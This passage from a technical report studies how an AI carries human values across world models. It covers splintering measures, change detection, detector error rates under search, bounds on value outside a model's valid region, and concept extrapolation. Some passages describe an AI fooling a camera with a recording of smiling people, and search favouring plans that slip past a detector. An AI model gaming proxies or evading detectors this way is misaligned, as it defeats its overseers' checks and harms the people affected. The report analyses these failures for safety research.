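where d is its distance from the recorded reward R on the training data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest expected value of r that any policy can reach. The measure of splintering is

Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r)

The first term is what the candidates could reach if each had its own policy, and the second is what they can reach with a single policy. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the AI should treat its reward as ambiguous.

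With a weight of one half for clicks and one half for smiles, suppose the AI has three options:

| Option | Clicks | Smiles | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Nag people until they click | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Tell jokes until people forget the survey | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Separate policies would reach ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, but the best single policy reaches 0.8, so the measure is 0.2. If answering questions well were the AI's only option, the measure would be 0. The same data can therefore become ambiguous when the AI gains new options.

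Adding a drug that makes people smile and click "happy" whatever they feel would lower the measure to 0, because the drug scores 1 on both counts, even though this option most needs an alarm. The measure detects conflict between the listed candidates, so it can't detect a feature missing from all of them. It also requires finding the best policy for every candidate, which would be a lot of work in a realistic setting.

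The post also warns that an AI's own policy can break correlations that held in its training data. An AI that enforces the law may have been trained while the law was fixed, and later become powerful enough to influence it. "The law is enforced" then no longer means what it did, since the AI could make it true by changing what the law requires.

*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) proposes a measure, L, for comparing two whole models, such as those before and after a scientific discovery. Each model is a set of features with a probability distribution, and a relation specifies which situations in the two models correspond. L is the smallest total change to the two distributions that would let both come from one underlying model. The companion post *Generalised models* gives the example of Newtonian mechanics and relativity, which are approximately equivalent at low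 energies.

Suppose two models of a waterworks agree about everything except the probability of a burst main, which is 1% in one and 0.01% in the other. L is 2 × 0.0099, or about 0.02, whether a burst would cause a puddle or flood the town. Armstrong points out that L can be low merely because the situations where the models differ are unlikely, and that L ignores how the features themselves have changed. L could help someone decide how much of an old map to recheck, but an AI can't use it to detect that it has just entered one of the situations where the models differ.

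### Noticing that the world has changed

A map can also stop being valid in states where it used to work. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, study how scientists should deal with this. They call everything a model leaves out its "context". If a model includes only a switch and the lights it controls, the power supply is part of the context. When the power fails, the right model changes, although nothing that the old model includes has changed. Adding the power supply to the model helps only until a bulb burns out or a wire breaks, since every model has to leave something out.

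Using a model can make it wrong. For years penicillin reliably reduced staphylococcus infections, but after mass production began, resistant strains became more common and the drug became less effective against the bacteria as a group.

The most damaging example that Kummerfeld and Danks describe is the 1992 collapse of the North Atlantic cod fishery, in which the cod population fell to less than 1% of its original size. The scientists who set the catch limits couldn't count the fish directly. Surveys with standard equipment had a fairly stable relation to the number of fish, but they were expensive, so the scientists relied mostly on how much commercial boats caught for a given effort. Better boats and equipment can keep such catches high while the number of fish falls. Kummerfeld and Danks blame the collapse on the assumption that the relationships between the variables had stayed the same.

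A proposed requirement for methods of inquiry is diligence, which means roughly that errors stay bounded when the world changes. Diligence has been shown to be incompatible with consistency, the property of settling on the right model as data accumulate, provided the world stays the same.

A simple monitor for a map shows how consistency can conflict with quick detection. Suppose the map's predictions fail to match a noisy sensor in 5% of readings while the map is valid, and in 50% once it isn't. The monitor averages all readings so far and raises an alarm when the share of mismatches passes 27.5%, halfway between the two. It is consistent, because its chance of a false alarm shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate while the map is valid. But if the map stops being valid after 1,000 readings, the monitor takes about 1,000 more to detect the change, and after a million it takes about a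 million more.

A second monitor uses only the last 20 readings and raises an alarm if at least five are mismatches. Twenty readings after a change, it has a 99.4% chance of raising an alarm, regardless of how many readings came before the change. But about one in 400 blocks of 20 readings triggers a false alarm, and collecting more data doesn't reduce this rate.

A more sophisticated rule would not avoid this conflict. Suppose that, while the map stays valid, a consistent monitor has a probability δ of wrongly reporting a change at a given time. Any sequence of m readings that can occur under the new conditions can also occur by chance under the old ones, with at least 1/10ᵐ of the probability, because a mismatch is ten times rarer under the old conditions. So the chance that the monitor reports a real change m readings after it happens is at most 10ᵐ × δ. For a consistent monitor, δ must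 approach zero as the record grows, so for any fixed m this chance does too.

Kummerfeld and Danks write about scientists, but a program that monitors a map learns from data in the same way, so the same choice applies. If an AI is changing its surroundings, its old records are a poor guide to the present, and it is usually better to accept a steady rate of false alarms.

### Error rates and the effect of search

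Suppose 1% of the states an AI meets lie outside every map. A detector catches 90% of these and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest. The first column of numbers shows the results for 10,000 states.

| | 1% outside | 30% outside |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Outside, passed | 10 | 300 |
| Inside, flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Inside, passed | 9,405 | 6,650 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 89% |
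| Share of passed states that lie outside | 0.1% | 4.3% |

The detector works well even though most of its alarms are false, because only about one in a thousand of the states it passes lies outside every map. The false alarms may still tempt the people who handle them to raise the threshold.

The second column shows the same detector when the AI searches for plans that score highly. A map can overvalue states outside its region, as map A does when pump 2 runs against a shut valve, so the search tends to select them. If 30% of the candidates lie outside as a result, the share of passed states that lie outside rises about 40-fold, to 4.3%. The share of alarms that are real also rises, from 15% to 89%, so someone who judged the detector by its alarms would think it had improved.

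The 4.3% figure still assumes that the detector catches 90% of the outside states. A search for high scores may also favour states that the detector misses, since unusual plans that look ordinary pass the detector. If it catches only half of the outside states, about 18% of the passed candidates lie outside.

The AI also picks the highest-scoring plan that passes the detector, and in the worst case, any plan outside the maps scores higher than all those inside. Then, if ten plans pass and each independently has a 4.3% chance of lying outside, the chosen plan lies outside 36% of the time. With a hundred plans, it does so 99% of the time. Even at the original rate of 0.1%, a hundred plans would give a 10% chance. So limiting how many plans the AI compares reduces the risk without any change to the detector.

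Moving the threshold to bring the share back down to 0.1% requires cutting the detector's miss rate from 10% to about 0.2%, or even lower if false alarms increase. The number of good plans this rules out depends on how well the detector's scores separate states inside the maps from states outside them. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the original threshold catches 90% of outside states and wrongly flags 5% of inside states. The threshold that restores 0.1% then flags about 55% of inside states, so the AI would have to give up more than half of its good plans.

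Adding a second detector can reduce misses with fewer false alarms than lowering the threshold of the first. If two detectors have the original rates, err independently, and can each flag a state alone, together they miss 1% of outside states and flag about 10% of inside ones. During the search, about 0.5% of the candidates that pass would then lie outside. But a classifier and a distance measure that use the same activations are unlikely to err independently. The errors of a classifier and the same-label test are more likely to be independent, because the test runs the model forward instead of examining a single state.

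Someone who can put costs on the two kinds of error can calculate the threshold directly. Let q be the share of candidates that lie outside, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The detector should flag a state if its score is at least

(F/M) × (1 − q)/q

times as likely for an outside state as for an inside one. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, this ratio is about 0.1 when q is 1% and about 0.002 when q is 30%. A threshold chosen from the AI's past operation will therefore be too lenient once the AI starts to search.

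Both q and the miss rate have to come from candidates that the search itself produces. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of passed candidates lie outside the map, an evaluator has to check about 3,000 of them and find none outside. The evaluator has to repeat this check whenever the AI gains new actions or searches more widely, because either can change the states it proposes.

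## What a transferred value can claim outside the maps

Even a perfect detector can only identify which states lie outside the maps. An AI still has to choose between plans that might end in such states, and the person has never said what those states are worth. We can nevertheless put bounds on the value of such a plan, and sometimes we can rank two plans exactly.

### A utility that exists only where a map holds

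Suppose the person in the waterworks gives a supply of W units the utility u(W) = W/4. This runs from 0 for dry taps to 1 for the most the pumps can deliver. Value transfer uses a map to turn this into a utility over the AI's states. For a state s and a local map with translation τ,

U(s) = u(τ(s)) if s lies in the map's region of validity

and U(s) has no value if s lies outside every region. This also assumes that u depends only on covered variables, which failed in the example of comfort and consent.

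The restriction to the region matters because the formulas still return a value for the supply after the water main has burst. With the valve open and the pumps at (2, 1), u converts map A's answer into 0.75. But some houses uphill of the break may have water while others have flooded cellars. The person has no settled view of how good or bad that situation is, and 0.75 is not an estimate of its value to them.

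If two maps both cover a state, they must give it the same utility. Maps A and B meet this condition because they agree on their overlap. If map B gives the supply in litres, with 10 litres to a unit, the person's utility must become litres/40. Otherwise a supply of 10 litres would have a utility of 2.5 instead of 0.25.

Equal utility is a weaker requirement than equal values. Suppose someone wrongly claims that map A holds when the valve is shut. With the pumps at (1, 2), map A then gives 3 and map B gives 1, but both values have the same utility for a person who cares only whether the taps run. With the pumps at (0, 2), map A gives 2 and map B gives 0, and these have different utilities even for her. If nobody can tell which map is wrong, the safe choice is to treat states like the second as uncovered.

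### Why zero and average are both value judgements

Suppose the AI can choose between two policies. Policy 1 keeps the water pressure low. The main bursts with probability 0.02, and if the main holds, utility averages 0.7. Policy 2 raises the pressure. The main bursts with probability 0.3, and if the main holds, utility averages 0.9. A burst is the only way either policy can reach an uncovered state, so the exit probabilities are 0.02 and 0.3.

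The simplest way to handle a missing value is to count it as zero, but which policy looks better depends on the number chosen.

| Utility assigned to burst states | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.686 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.78 |
| The policy's own average when the main holds | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Zero has no special meaning on a utility scale. Subtracting 1 from every utility doesn't change the person's preferences, but the scale now runs from −1 to 0, so zero is the utility of the best possible outcome instead of the worst. Counting burst states as zero then gives policy 1 an expected utility of −0.294 and policy 2 one of −0.07, which reverses their ranking.

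An objective that leaves something out has the same problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer, Alice, rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought of. Her reward function doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others.

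Ignoring the uncovered states and averaging over the rest is less neutral than it looks. It amounts to the last row of the table, which values a burst main at 0.7 if policy 1 caused it and at 0.9 if policy 2 did, even if the damage is identical. The average also measures only how well each policy does when nothing goes wrong. Statisticians face the same temptation when their records don't cover a policy they want to judge. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace such a policy with one the records do cover, and notes that this no longer evaluates the original policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Charles Manski criticizes his fellow economists for a similar habit, comparing them to the drunk who looks for his key under a lamppost because that is where the light is.

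### Bounds on the value of a policy

A policy's expected utility has two parts:

V = (1 − q)·m + q·v

Here q is the exit probability, m is the average utility over covered states and v is the average utility over uncovered ones. We know the first term but not v. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, so does v, and therefore

(1 − q)·m ≤ V ≤ (1 − q)·m + q

Policy 1 has a value between 0.686 and 0.706, and policy 2 has a value between 0.63 and 0.93. Policy 1 could be better by up to 0.076 or worse by up to 0.244, so these ranges don't determine which policy is better.

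Economists call this partial identification, which means that the evidence confines a quantity to a range without fixing its value. *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (Manski, 1999) uses the same formula to bound how well a treatment would work for everyone when only some people have received it. If 70% of patients took a drug and 90% of those recovered, the recovery rate with everyone on the drug lies between 63% and 93%, the same range as for policy 2. The 30% who took something else correspond to the uncovered states. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses the same split to estimate the value of a new policy from records of an old one, with one term for situations in which the old policy sometimes took the action in question and another for those in which it never did. Neither paper discusses maps between world models,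 so applying their bounds to uncovered states is this report's own extension.

Ranking is harder in Manski's setting than in ours. Each patient gets only one treatment, so the share who didn't get one treatment and the share who didn't get the other add up to at least 1. Manski shows that the bounds on the difference between the two treatments therefore always include zero, whatever the records contain. In our setting, what we learn in a covered state applies to every policy that reaches it, and exit probabilities can be small. Here they add up to 0.32, which is the width of the range from −0.244 to 0.076.

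The bounds also show that making a burst less likely could settle the ranking. With an exit probability of 0.3, we can't be certain that policy 2 beats policy 1 even if policy 2 is perfect whenever the main holds, because its covered part would then be 0.7 and policy 1 might be worth 0.706. If someone strengthened the pipe and cut the probability of a burst to 0.21, the covered part of policy 2 would rise to 0.711, and policy 2 would be better whatever a burst is worth.

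If utility builds up over time, q in the formula becomes the expected share of time spent outside the maps. This can be much larger than the chance of leaving at any one step. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of leaving the maps for good. On average, the AI then spends about 37% of the plan outside them, so the bounds on its average utility are 0.37 apart.

### When the unknown part cancels

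Policy 3 also raises the pressure, and it acts exactly like policy 2 until the main has either burst or held. If the main holds, policy 3 then runs the pumps less well, and the utility averages 0.8 instead of 0.9. The covered part contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so policy 3 is worth between 0.56 and 0.86.

This range overlaps with the range for policy 2, which might suggest that their ranking is open as well. But the two policies reach the same uncovered states with the same probabilities, so whatever those states are worth adds the same amount to both:

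V2 − V3 = (0.63 + 0.3v) − (0.56 + 0.3v) = 0.07

Policy 2 is better by exactly 0.07, although we don't know the value of either. In general, the difference between two policies is the difference between their covered parts plus

sum over uncovered states s of [p(s) − p′(s)]·U(s)

where p(s) and p′(s) are the probabilities with which the policies reach s. Only states that the policies reach with different probabilities matter. This makes it worth comparing policies directly instead of calculating a range for each.

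Equal exit probabilities aren't enough. The states also have to match in everything the person cares about, including what happened on the way to them. If policy 3 burst the main with probability 0.3 in a different part of town, policy 2 could be anywhere from 0.23 worse to 0.37 better. If policy 3 warned residents before raising the pressure, its burst states would differ from those of policy 2, and the unknown parts would no longer cancel.

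Partial matches help too. Suppose that policy 1 causes the same kinds of burst as policy 2, only less often. Then

V2 − V1 = 0.28v − 0.056

and policy 2 is better if an average burst state is worth more than 0.2. The ranking is still open, but it now turns on a single question that someone could ask the person.

The limits of 0 and 1 used here came from the worst and best supplies in the covered states. Uncovered states may fall outside these limits, since a flooded town could easily be worse than dry taps. If a burst state could be as bad as −10, policy 1 might be worth only 0.486 and policy 2 might be worth −2.37. With no limits, even a tiny difference in the probability of reaching some uncovered state leaves the ranking open. A difference of one in a million could outweigh everything else if the state might be worth minus ten million. The result for policies 2 and 3 still holds, because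 it doesn't use the limits.

### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

Khan and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. For utilities, this would mean that

|U(s) − U(s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

for some constant L. Suppose every burst state is at distance 1 from a covered state with a utility of 0.8. If L is 0.1, burst states are worth between 0.7 and 0.9, so policy 2 is worth between 0.84 and 0.90 and clearly beats policy 1. This conclusion holds until L reaches about 0.55. Trying different values of L in this way shows how much a ranking depends on the assumption, and Khan and colleagues recommend it as a sensitivity analysis.

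They also prove that each unrecorded case gets its tightest limits directly from recorded cases, because going through another unrecorded case only makes the route longer. For maps, this means we can calculate the limits for each uncovered state separately.

The weak point is the distance measure, which Khan and colleagues leave to domain knowledge. An intact main and a burst one may differ in only one variable of the AI's model, so they can be very close by the AI's measure and far apart by the person's. Small changes often matter a great deal to people, as a signature on a consent form does.

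An assumption about direction can be easier to defend. Manski considers drugs for which a higher dose never worsens the disease and never removes a side effect. Trials of a few doses then limit the possible outcomes of untested doses. In the waterworks, we might assume a burst main is never better than an intact one with the same pump settings. If those settings would have given an average utility of 0.9, the upper limit for policy 2 falls from 0.93 to 0.90. This doesn't settle the ranking, and assumptions strong enough to do so are harder to believe. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

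### A person who has no ranking

The usual theory of expected utility assumes completeness, which means that a person can always say which of two options she prefers or that she is indifferent. Someone who has never considered burst mains may be unable to. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory without this assumption. In Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, a set of utility functions takes the place of a single one. The person prefers option p to option q, or is indifferent, exactly when

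expected utility of p ≥ expected utility of q, for every function in the set

They prove that such a set exists if the possible outcomes form a compact set, as any finite list does, and her preferences are transitive and meet the standard conditions of continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Independence means that if she prefers p to q, she still prefers p when both options carry the same chance of some third outcome.

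We can apply this to a transferred utility U by taking every function that equals U on the covered states and has any value from 0 to 1 on the others. All of these functions rank policy 2 above policy 3, but their rankings of policies 1 and 2 differ. The bursts cancelled in the previous example because policies 2 and 3 both carry a 0.3 chance of the same bursts, and under the independence condition a shared chance like this doesn't affect which policy is better. Someone who accepts independence should therefore prefer policy 2 to policy 3 even if she has no opinion about burst mains.

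Using the set also removes the problem with zero. Subtracting 1 from every function shifts the limits for uncovered states from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, and no ranking changes.

Aumann looked for one utility function that agrees with every preference the person has. Valuing all uncovered states at 0.5 gives such a function here, but it also ranks policy 2 above policy 1, where she has no preference. Dubra and colleagues object that nobody could recover her preferences from a single function like this, because it doesn't show where she is undecided.

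Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between policies 1 and 2, a small improvement to policy 2 would make her prefer it. But raising its average from 0.9 to 0.91 gives it a range of 0.637 to 0.937, which still leaves the two policies unranked.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about tastes from indecision about beliefs, and either can leave a value missing. A person may know exactly how bad it is to have no water, while no map tells us whether a given state of the AI's model leaves her without any. That gap is in our knowledge, and a better map would close it. She may also know all the facts and still be unsure what they are worth, as with the patient who could no longer form memories, and no map can settle that. Both cases lead to the same bounds.

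### Choosing when the ranking is open

Decision rules differ most when the familiar option is bad. Suppose a patient lives with severe pain, a state the maps cover, with a utility of 0.2. A new treatment has a 20% chance of leaving her in a covered state worth 0.95, and otherwise leads to a condition outside every map. The treatment is worth between 0.19 and 0.99, and it is better than living with the pain if the unfamiliar condition is worth more than 0.0125 on average.

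| Rule | Choice among policies 1, 2 and 3 | Pain or new treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Policy 1 | Pain |
| Fewest exits | Policy 1 | Pain |
| Smallest maximum regret | Policy 2 | Treatment |
| Ask the person | Depends on her answer | Depends on her answer |
| Act only on dominance | Not policy 3, otherwise open | Open |

#### The worst case and regret

The worst-case rule selects the policy with the highest lower limit. This protects against disaster, but the patient suffers certain pain for a difference of 0.01. Manski points out that the rule clearly makes sense against an opponent who picks the worst outcome for us. Otherwise, he considers it a matter of personal taste.

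The same bias appears in work on how governments should use evidence about a new policy. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) shows that, under a fairly mild condition, the worst-case rule keeps the existing policy whatever the data show. The rule also gives no answer if uncovered states can be arbitrarily bad and every policy has some chance of reaching one, because all the worst cases are then equally bad.

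Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would have done. Minimizing the largest possible regret avoids the bias toward the familiar. The patient could miss out on as much as 0.79 by staying in pain, but she can lose at most 0.01 by taking the treatment. The largest regret is 0.244 for policy 1, 0.076 for policy 2 and 0.146 for policy 3.

Where many separate cases need a decision, Manski shows that dividing them reduces the largest regret further. If many towns had the same waterworks, the best division would give policy 2 to a fraction

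0.244 / (0.244 + 0.076) ≈ 76%

of them and policy 1 to the rest, which lowers the largest average regret from 0.076 to about 0.058. People would also learn what a burst is like from the towns where one happened. Manski reports that many people find it unfair to treat identical cases differently. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that the results are unequal. Dividing cases is no help if there is only one town.

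Minimizing maximum regret doesn't always single out one rule either. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave enough undetermined, infinitely many rules for turning data into decisions minimize the maximum regret, and some recommend quite different actions on the same data. Regret also depends on the upper limit, just as the worst case depends on the lower one. If we assumed, without checking, that burst states could be worth up to 10, the largest regret for policy 1 would rise to 2.944.

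#### Avoiding exits

A rule that avoids states outside the maps needs no limits on their value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a robot that treats its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it. If those places had no lava, a reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behavior there. The robot therefore considers both possible, plans cautiously and goes around the lava. In another test, one sensor registered some squares as grass and another registered them as the target, and the robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one. This resembles using two maps and trusting them only where they match.

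Staying inside the maps doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Switching off both pumps in the waterworks keeps the pressure low and leads to a covered state with a utility of 0. A rule that only minimizes exits would allow this, even though the taps run dry. Doing nothing doesn't always minimize exits either, since an old main may burst if nobody repairs it.

Research on side effects (changes to the environment that the task doesn't require) has found related problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warns that comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing may lead it to avoid its task, or to restore the original situation after completing it. *Be Considerate* (2021) calls avoiding side effects a proxy for what we care about, since a change that harms one party may help another. Side effects differ from uncovered states, but a rule against either can rule out improvements.

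*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that we should expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences. If states outside the maps are also likely to be worse than familiar ones, it is reasonable to be cautious and guess a low value for them. This argument is weak for the patient, whose present state reflects nobody's preferences.

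The other reply is that caution now leaves room for correction later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) argues that if an AI avoids effects that reduce value for the true task, its designers can correct a wrong objective afterwards. An AI that keeps to the maps today can use a better map tomorrow, but it can't undo the flooding of a town. The case for caution is therefore strong where waiting does little harm and leaving the maps could do irreversible damage, but weak where waiting does serious harm.

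#### Asking the person

The AI could also ask the person what the uncovered states are worth. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), an agent encounters environments in batches, and a person answers a fixed number of queries about each one. The agent plans for the rewards it is most certain of. The method adapted quickly to features the agent had not seen before.

Asking works best when the bounds have already narrowed the question. There is no need to ask about policies 2 and 3, and for policies 1 and 2 it is enough to ask whether the kind of burst they cause is worth more than 0.2. The bounds also limit the value of an answer. An AI that would otherwise choose policy 2 can gain at most 0.076 by asking, so it shouldn't ask if asking would lose more value than that.

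No map covers the state, so the AI can't reliably describe it in the person's terms. If it reported "the supply is 3", she would approve of a burst main. She needs to see photographs, measurements or the street itself, and for a state that doesn't exist yet she may have to rely on predictions. If her concept doesn't settle the case, her answer may also depend on the wording of the question. Such an answer is more a decision to extend her values than a discovery about them, and the next section discusses such decisions.

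#### Acting only on dominance

Finally, the AI could act only when every function in the set agrees, and otherwise leave the decision alone. This rule never overrides a preference the person might have, but it seldom gives an answer unless the policies share their exits.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a version of this for someone choosing a policy using noisy data that can't fully determine which policy is better. They show that every rule for turning the data into a decision is undominated. Suppose one rule did at least as well as another in every possible world. Some data are compatible both with worlds where the new policy helps and with worlds where it harms. The first rule would have to adopt the policy at least as often as the second to do as well where it helps, and no more often to do as well where it harms. The two rules would therefore adopt it equally often, and with normally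 distributed noise this means they are the same rule.

A system that does nothing without a verdict also favors the status quo, so the patient stays in pain. If it instead treats every open comparison as permission to switch, it could move from policy 2 to policy 1 and then from policy 1 to policy 3, since both comparisons are open, and end up exactly 0.07 worse off than if it had stayed with policy 2. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has passed up and never switching to one that is worse than any of them.

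Dominance therefore works better as a filter than as a complete rule. It removes policy 3 without any judgement about burst mains, and one of the other rules can then choose between policies 1 and 2. Manski similarly holds that when treatments can't be ranked, a planner can still choose one, but she can't claim it is the best.

### Probabilities that hold only inside the model

Every number so far, including the exit probabilities, comes from a model of what the AI's actions will do. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, warn against treating such numbers as facts about the world. They argue that we can't express the possibility of an event within a model that can't simulate it, and they call such events Big Surprises. If the AI's model has no variable for the state of the pipe, it will assign a burst main zero probability, and policy 2 will appear to have no exits. A detector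 that misses some uncovered states also makes the estimated exit probability too low.

Their main example is the forecast of global temperature in 2100. Climate models gave a range with a 90% probability of containing the true value. The experts who wrote the assessment put that probability at only about two thirds. Their judgment moved about 23 percentage points of probability outside the range, which affected the forecast more than many thousands of hours spent refining it.

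We can add such a judgement to the bounds. Suppose the model misses something important with probability b, and in that case the utility could be anything from 0 to 1. The limits become

(1 − b)(1 − q)·m and (1 − b)[(1 − q)·m + q] + b

With b at 5%, the range for policy 1 grows from 0.686–0.706 to about 0.652–0.721, more than three times as wide. The difference between policies 2 and 3 is also no longer exact. If the two policies could meet different surprises, policy 2 is better by between 0.0165 and 0.1165, and once b exceeds about 6.5%, either policy could be better. Surprises that happen while both policies are still doing the same thing cancel out of the comparison, so only those after the main has held count toward b.

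Thompson and Smith describe two ways to estimate b. For forecasts like tomorrow's weather, people can compare many predictions with outcomes, using cases that played no part in building the model. An operator could do the same for routine pressure changes by comparing how often the model predicted a burst with how often one occurred. For forecasts like the climate in 2100, no such record will exist in time for the decision, so someone has to judge how far to trust the model based on how well it reproduces the past and on its known shortcomings. The same is usually true of a plan that an AI will carry out only once.

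More detail in the model doesn't necessarily help. Thompson and Smith argue that in a chaotic system, a slight error in the equations can eventually make the predicted probabilities badly wrong, even if the starting point is exactly right. They add that nobody would rely on a detailed weather forecast for this day next year, although a simulation can produce one. An AI's model can likewise produce an exit probability for a plan of any length. If the model has been tested only a month ahead, a cautious evaluator can count everything after the first month as uncovered. For a year-long plan, the bounds on average utility are then at least eleven twelfths apart.

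## Extending human concepts to states that no map covers

When a state lies outside every map, an AI can work with bounds on its value, or someone can extend the person's concept so that it applies there. Suppose the pumps push 3 units of water into the burst main, the houses uphill of the break get 1 unit between them, and the rest get nothing. "Supply" could mean the water that leaves the works (3), the water that comes out of taps (1), or what the town would get if every house had only as much as the worst-served one (0). In every state the person had met before, the houses shared the water equally and none leaked, so the three readings always gave the same number.

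Under her utility of W/4, a burst like this is worth 0.75, 0.25 or 0, depending on the reading. If all bursts are like this one, the first two readings favor policy 2 from the previous section and the third favors policy 1. Nothing she has said so far settles which reading to use. Even so, people disagree about whether there is a right answer, and a good way to compare their positions is to ask what each would count as a wrong extension.

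### Matching the structure of two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a method for translating an agent's utility function U from the states of its old model, O0, to those of a new one, O1. In both models, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a hidden state, and that state produces a sensor reading. Each model consists of a matrix T of transition probabilities for each action and a matrix A that gives the probability of each reading in each state.

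De Blanc looks for a function φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of the new state is the average of U over that distribution. To choose φ, he also needs a function in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With a good pair, either model can simulate the other: one can translate a state, predict the result of an action in the other model, translate back, and arrive at the right prediction. He picks the pair that minimizes

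sum over actions x of D(T1ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹·T0ˣ·φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0·φ)

plus the same expression with the two models exchanged. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of error in the forest example. (The paper's formula has an extra φ⁻¹ or φ in the sensor terms, which the sizes of the matrices don't allow. Its explanation in words fits the version here.) The condition resembles the one for causal abstraction, but a search finds the map and nobody has to say what any state means.

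His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches from random starting points matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about one half each. The utility is therefore 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would expect.

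If the agent had wanted the old second square instead, the new middle square would get a utility of about 0.5. The method assigns every new state a value this way, but we can't tell from the number whether the middle square half satisfies the goal or whether the goal doesn't determine if that square counts.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that the two models have nearly the same structure. Under this method, an extension is wrong if another one gives a better match. That test is clear, but it measures how well the models predict each other, which may not be what the person cares about.

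Suppose an AI watches a room through a camera. Its old model has two states, "happy" and "unhappy", and the camera shows smiles only in the "happy" state. The AI can help the people, play a recording of smiling people in front of the camera, or do nothing. The old model predicts that helping and playing the recording both lead to "happy", and that doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. The new model adds a third state, in which the people are unhappy but the recording hides them from the camera.

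The recording state looks the same on camera as "happy" and responds to all three actions in the same way, once we translate the results. The best φ therefore sends it to "happy", and the AI has no reason to prefer helping over playing the recording. De Blanc rejects utility functions defined over sensor readings, because a reward signal is only a proxy for changes in the world. But his method uses those readings to match states, so it can reintroduce the same problem.

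### When features that went together come apart

People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. Then surgeons learned to keep patients alive while their hearts were stopped. In *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), Franklin, Gorman and colleagues imagine a police AI that keeps the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features, and that a model splinters when those features separate. Concept extrapolation is their name for extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

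Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote that paper, had already proposed a formalism. Besides its features and their probability distribution Q, a model in *Generalised models* has a set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that it allows. When a finer model replaces a coarser one, a map q sends new environments to the old ones they refine. Let R be a reward function on the old model. A reward function R* on the new model extends it if

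R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. The reward splinters if several natural extensions meet this condition and disagree about the environments without one.

Armstrong's standard case is an AI that people train on videos of happy and sad people, with a higher reward for the happy ones. In the training data, a video shows happy people exactly when the people in it were happy. The AI's later model treats these as two features:

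| People happy? | Video shows happy people? | In the training data? | Reward for happy people | Reward for happy videos | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three reward functions are correct extensions, and so is every other weighted average of the first two. An AI that adopts the second could fill the universe with videos. "Natural" means roughly "simple", but the formalism doesn't define it exactly, and it has to rule out stranger candidates, such as a reward for happy people that reverses next March. Armstrong told AXRP that he didn't know whether the formalism would be useful except as a tool for thinking.

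Concept extrapolation has two stages. The AI first generates several extensions that fit the old cases, then either asks someone to choose among them or acts on a cautious mixture. Armstrong considers the first stage harder. Once the AI is unsure whether its concept refers to happy people or to videos of them, he thinks most of the problem is solved, because a single answer from a person can settle it. He strongly believes, without proof, that the right candidate is easy to generate. The videos fit the training data best, but an AI with a good model of the world should find "the people in them are happy" a far simpler explanation than anything involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

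The number of candidates depends on what the AI sees next. In Armstrong's example, pictures are labelled "zero" if they show one zero above another, and "one" if they show two ones. People see two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also work. If the AI then sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the two whole digits. If it sees pictures with half of one digit joined to half of another, different candidates become useful.

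### Acting on a mixture

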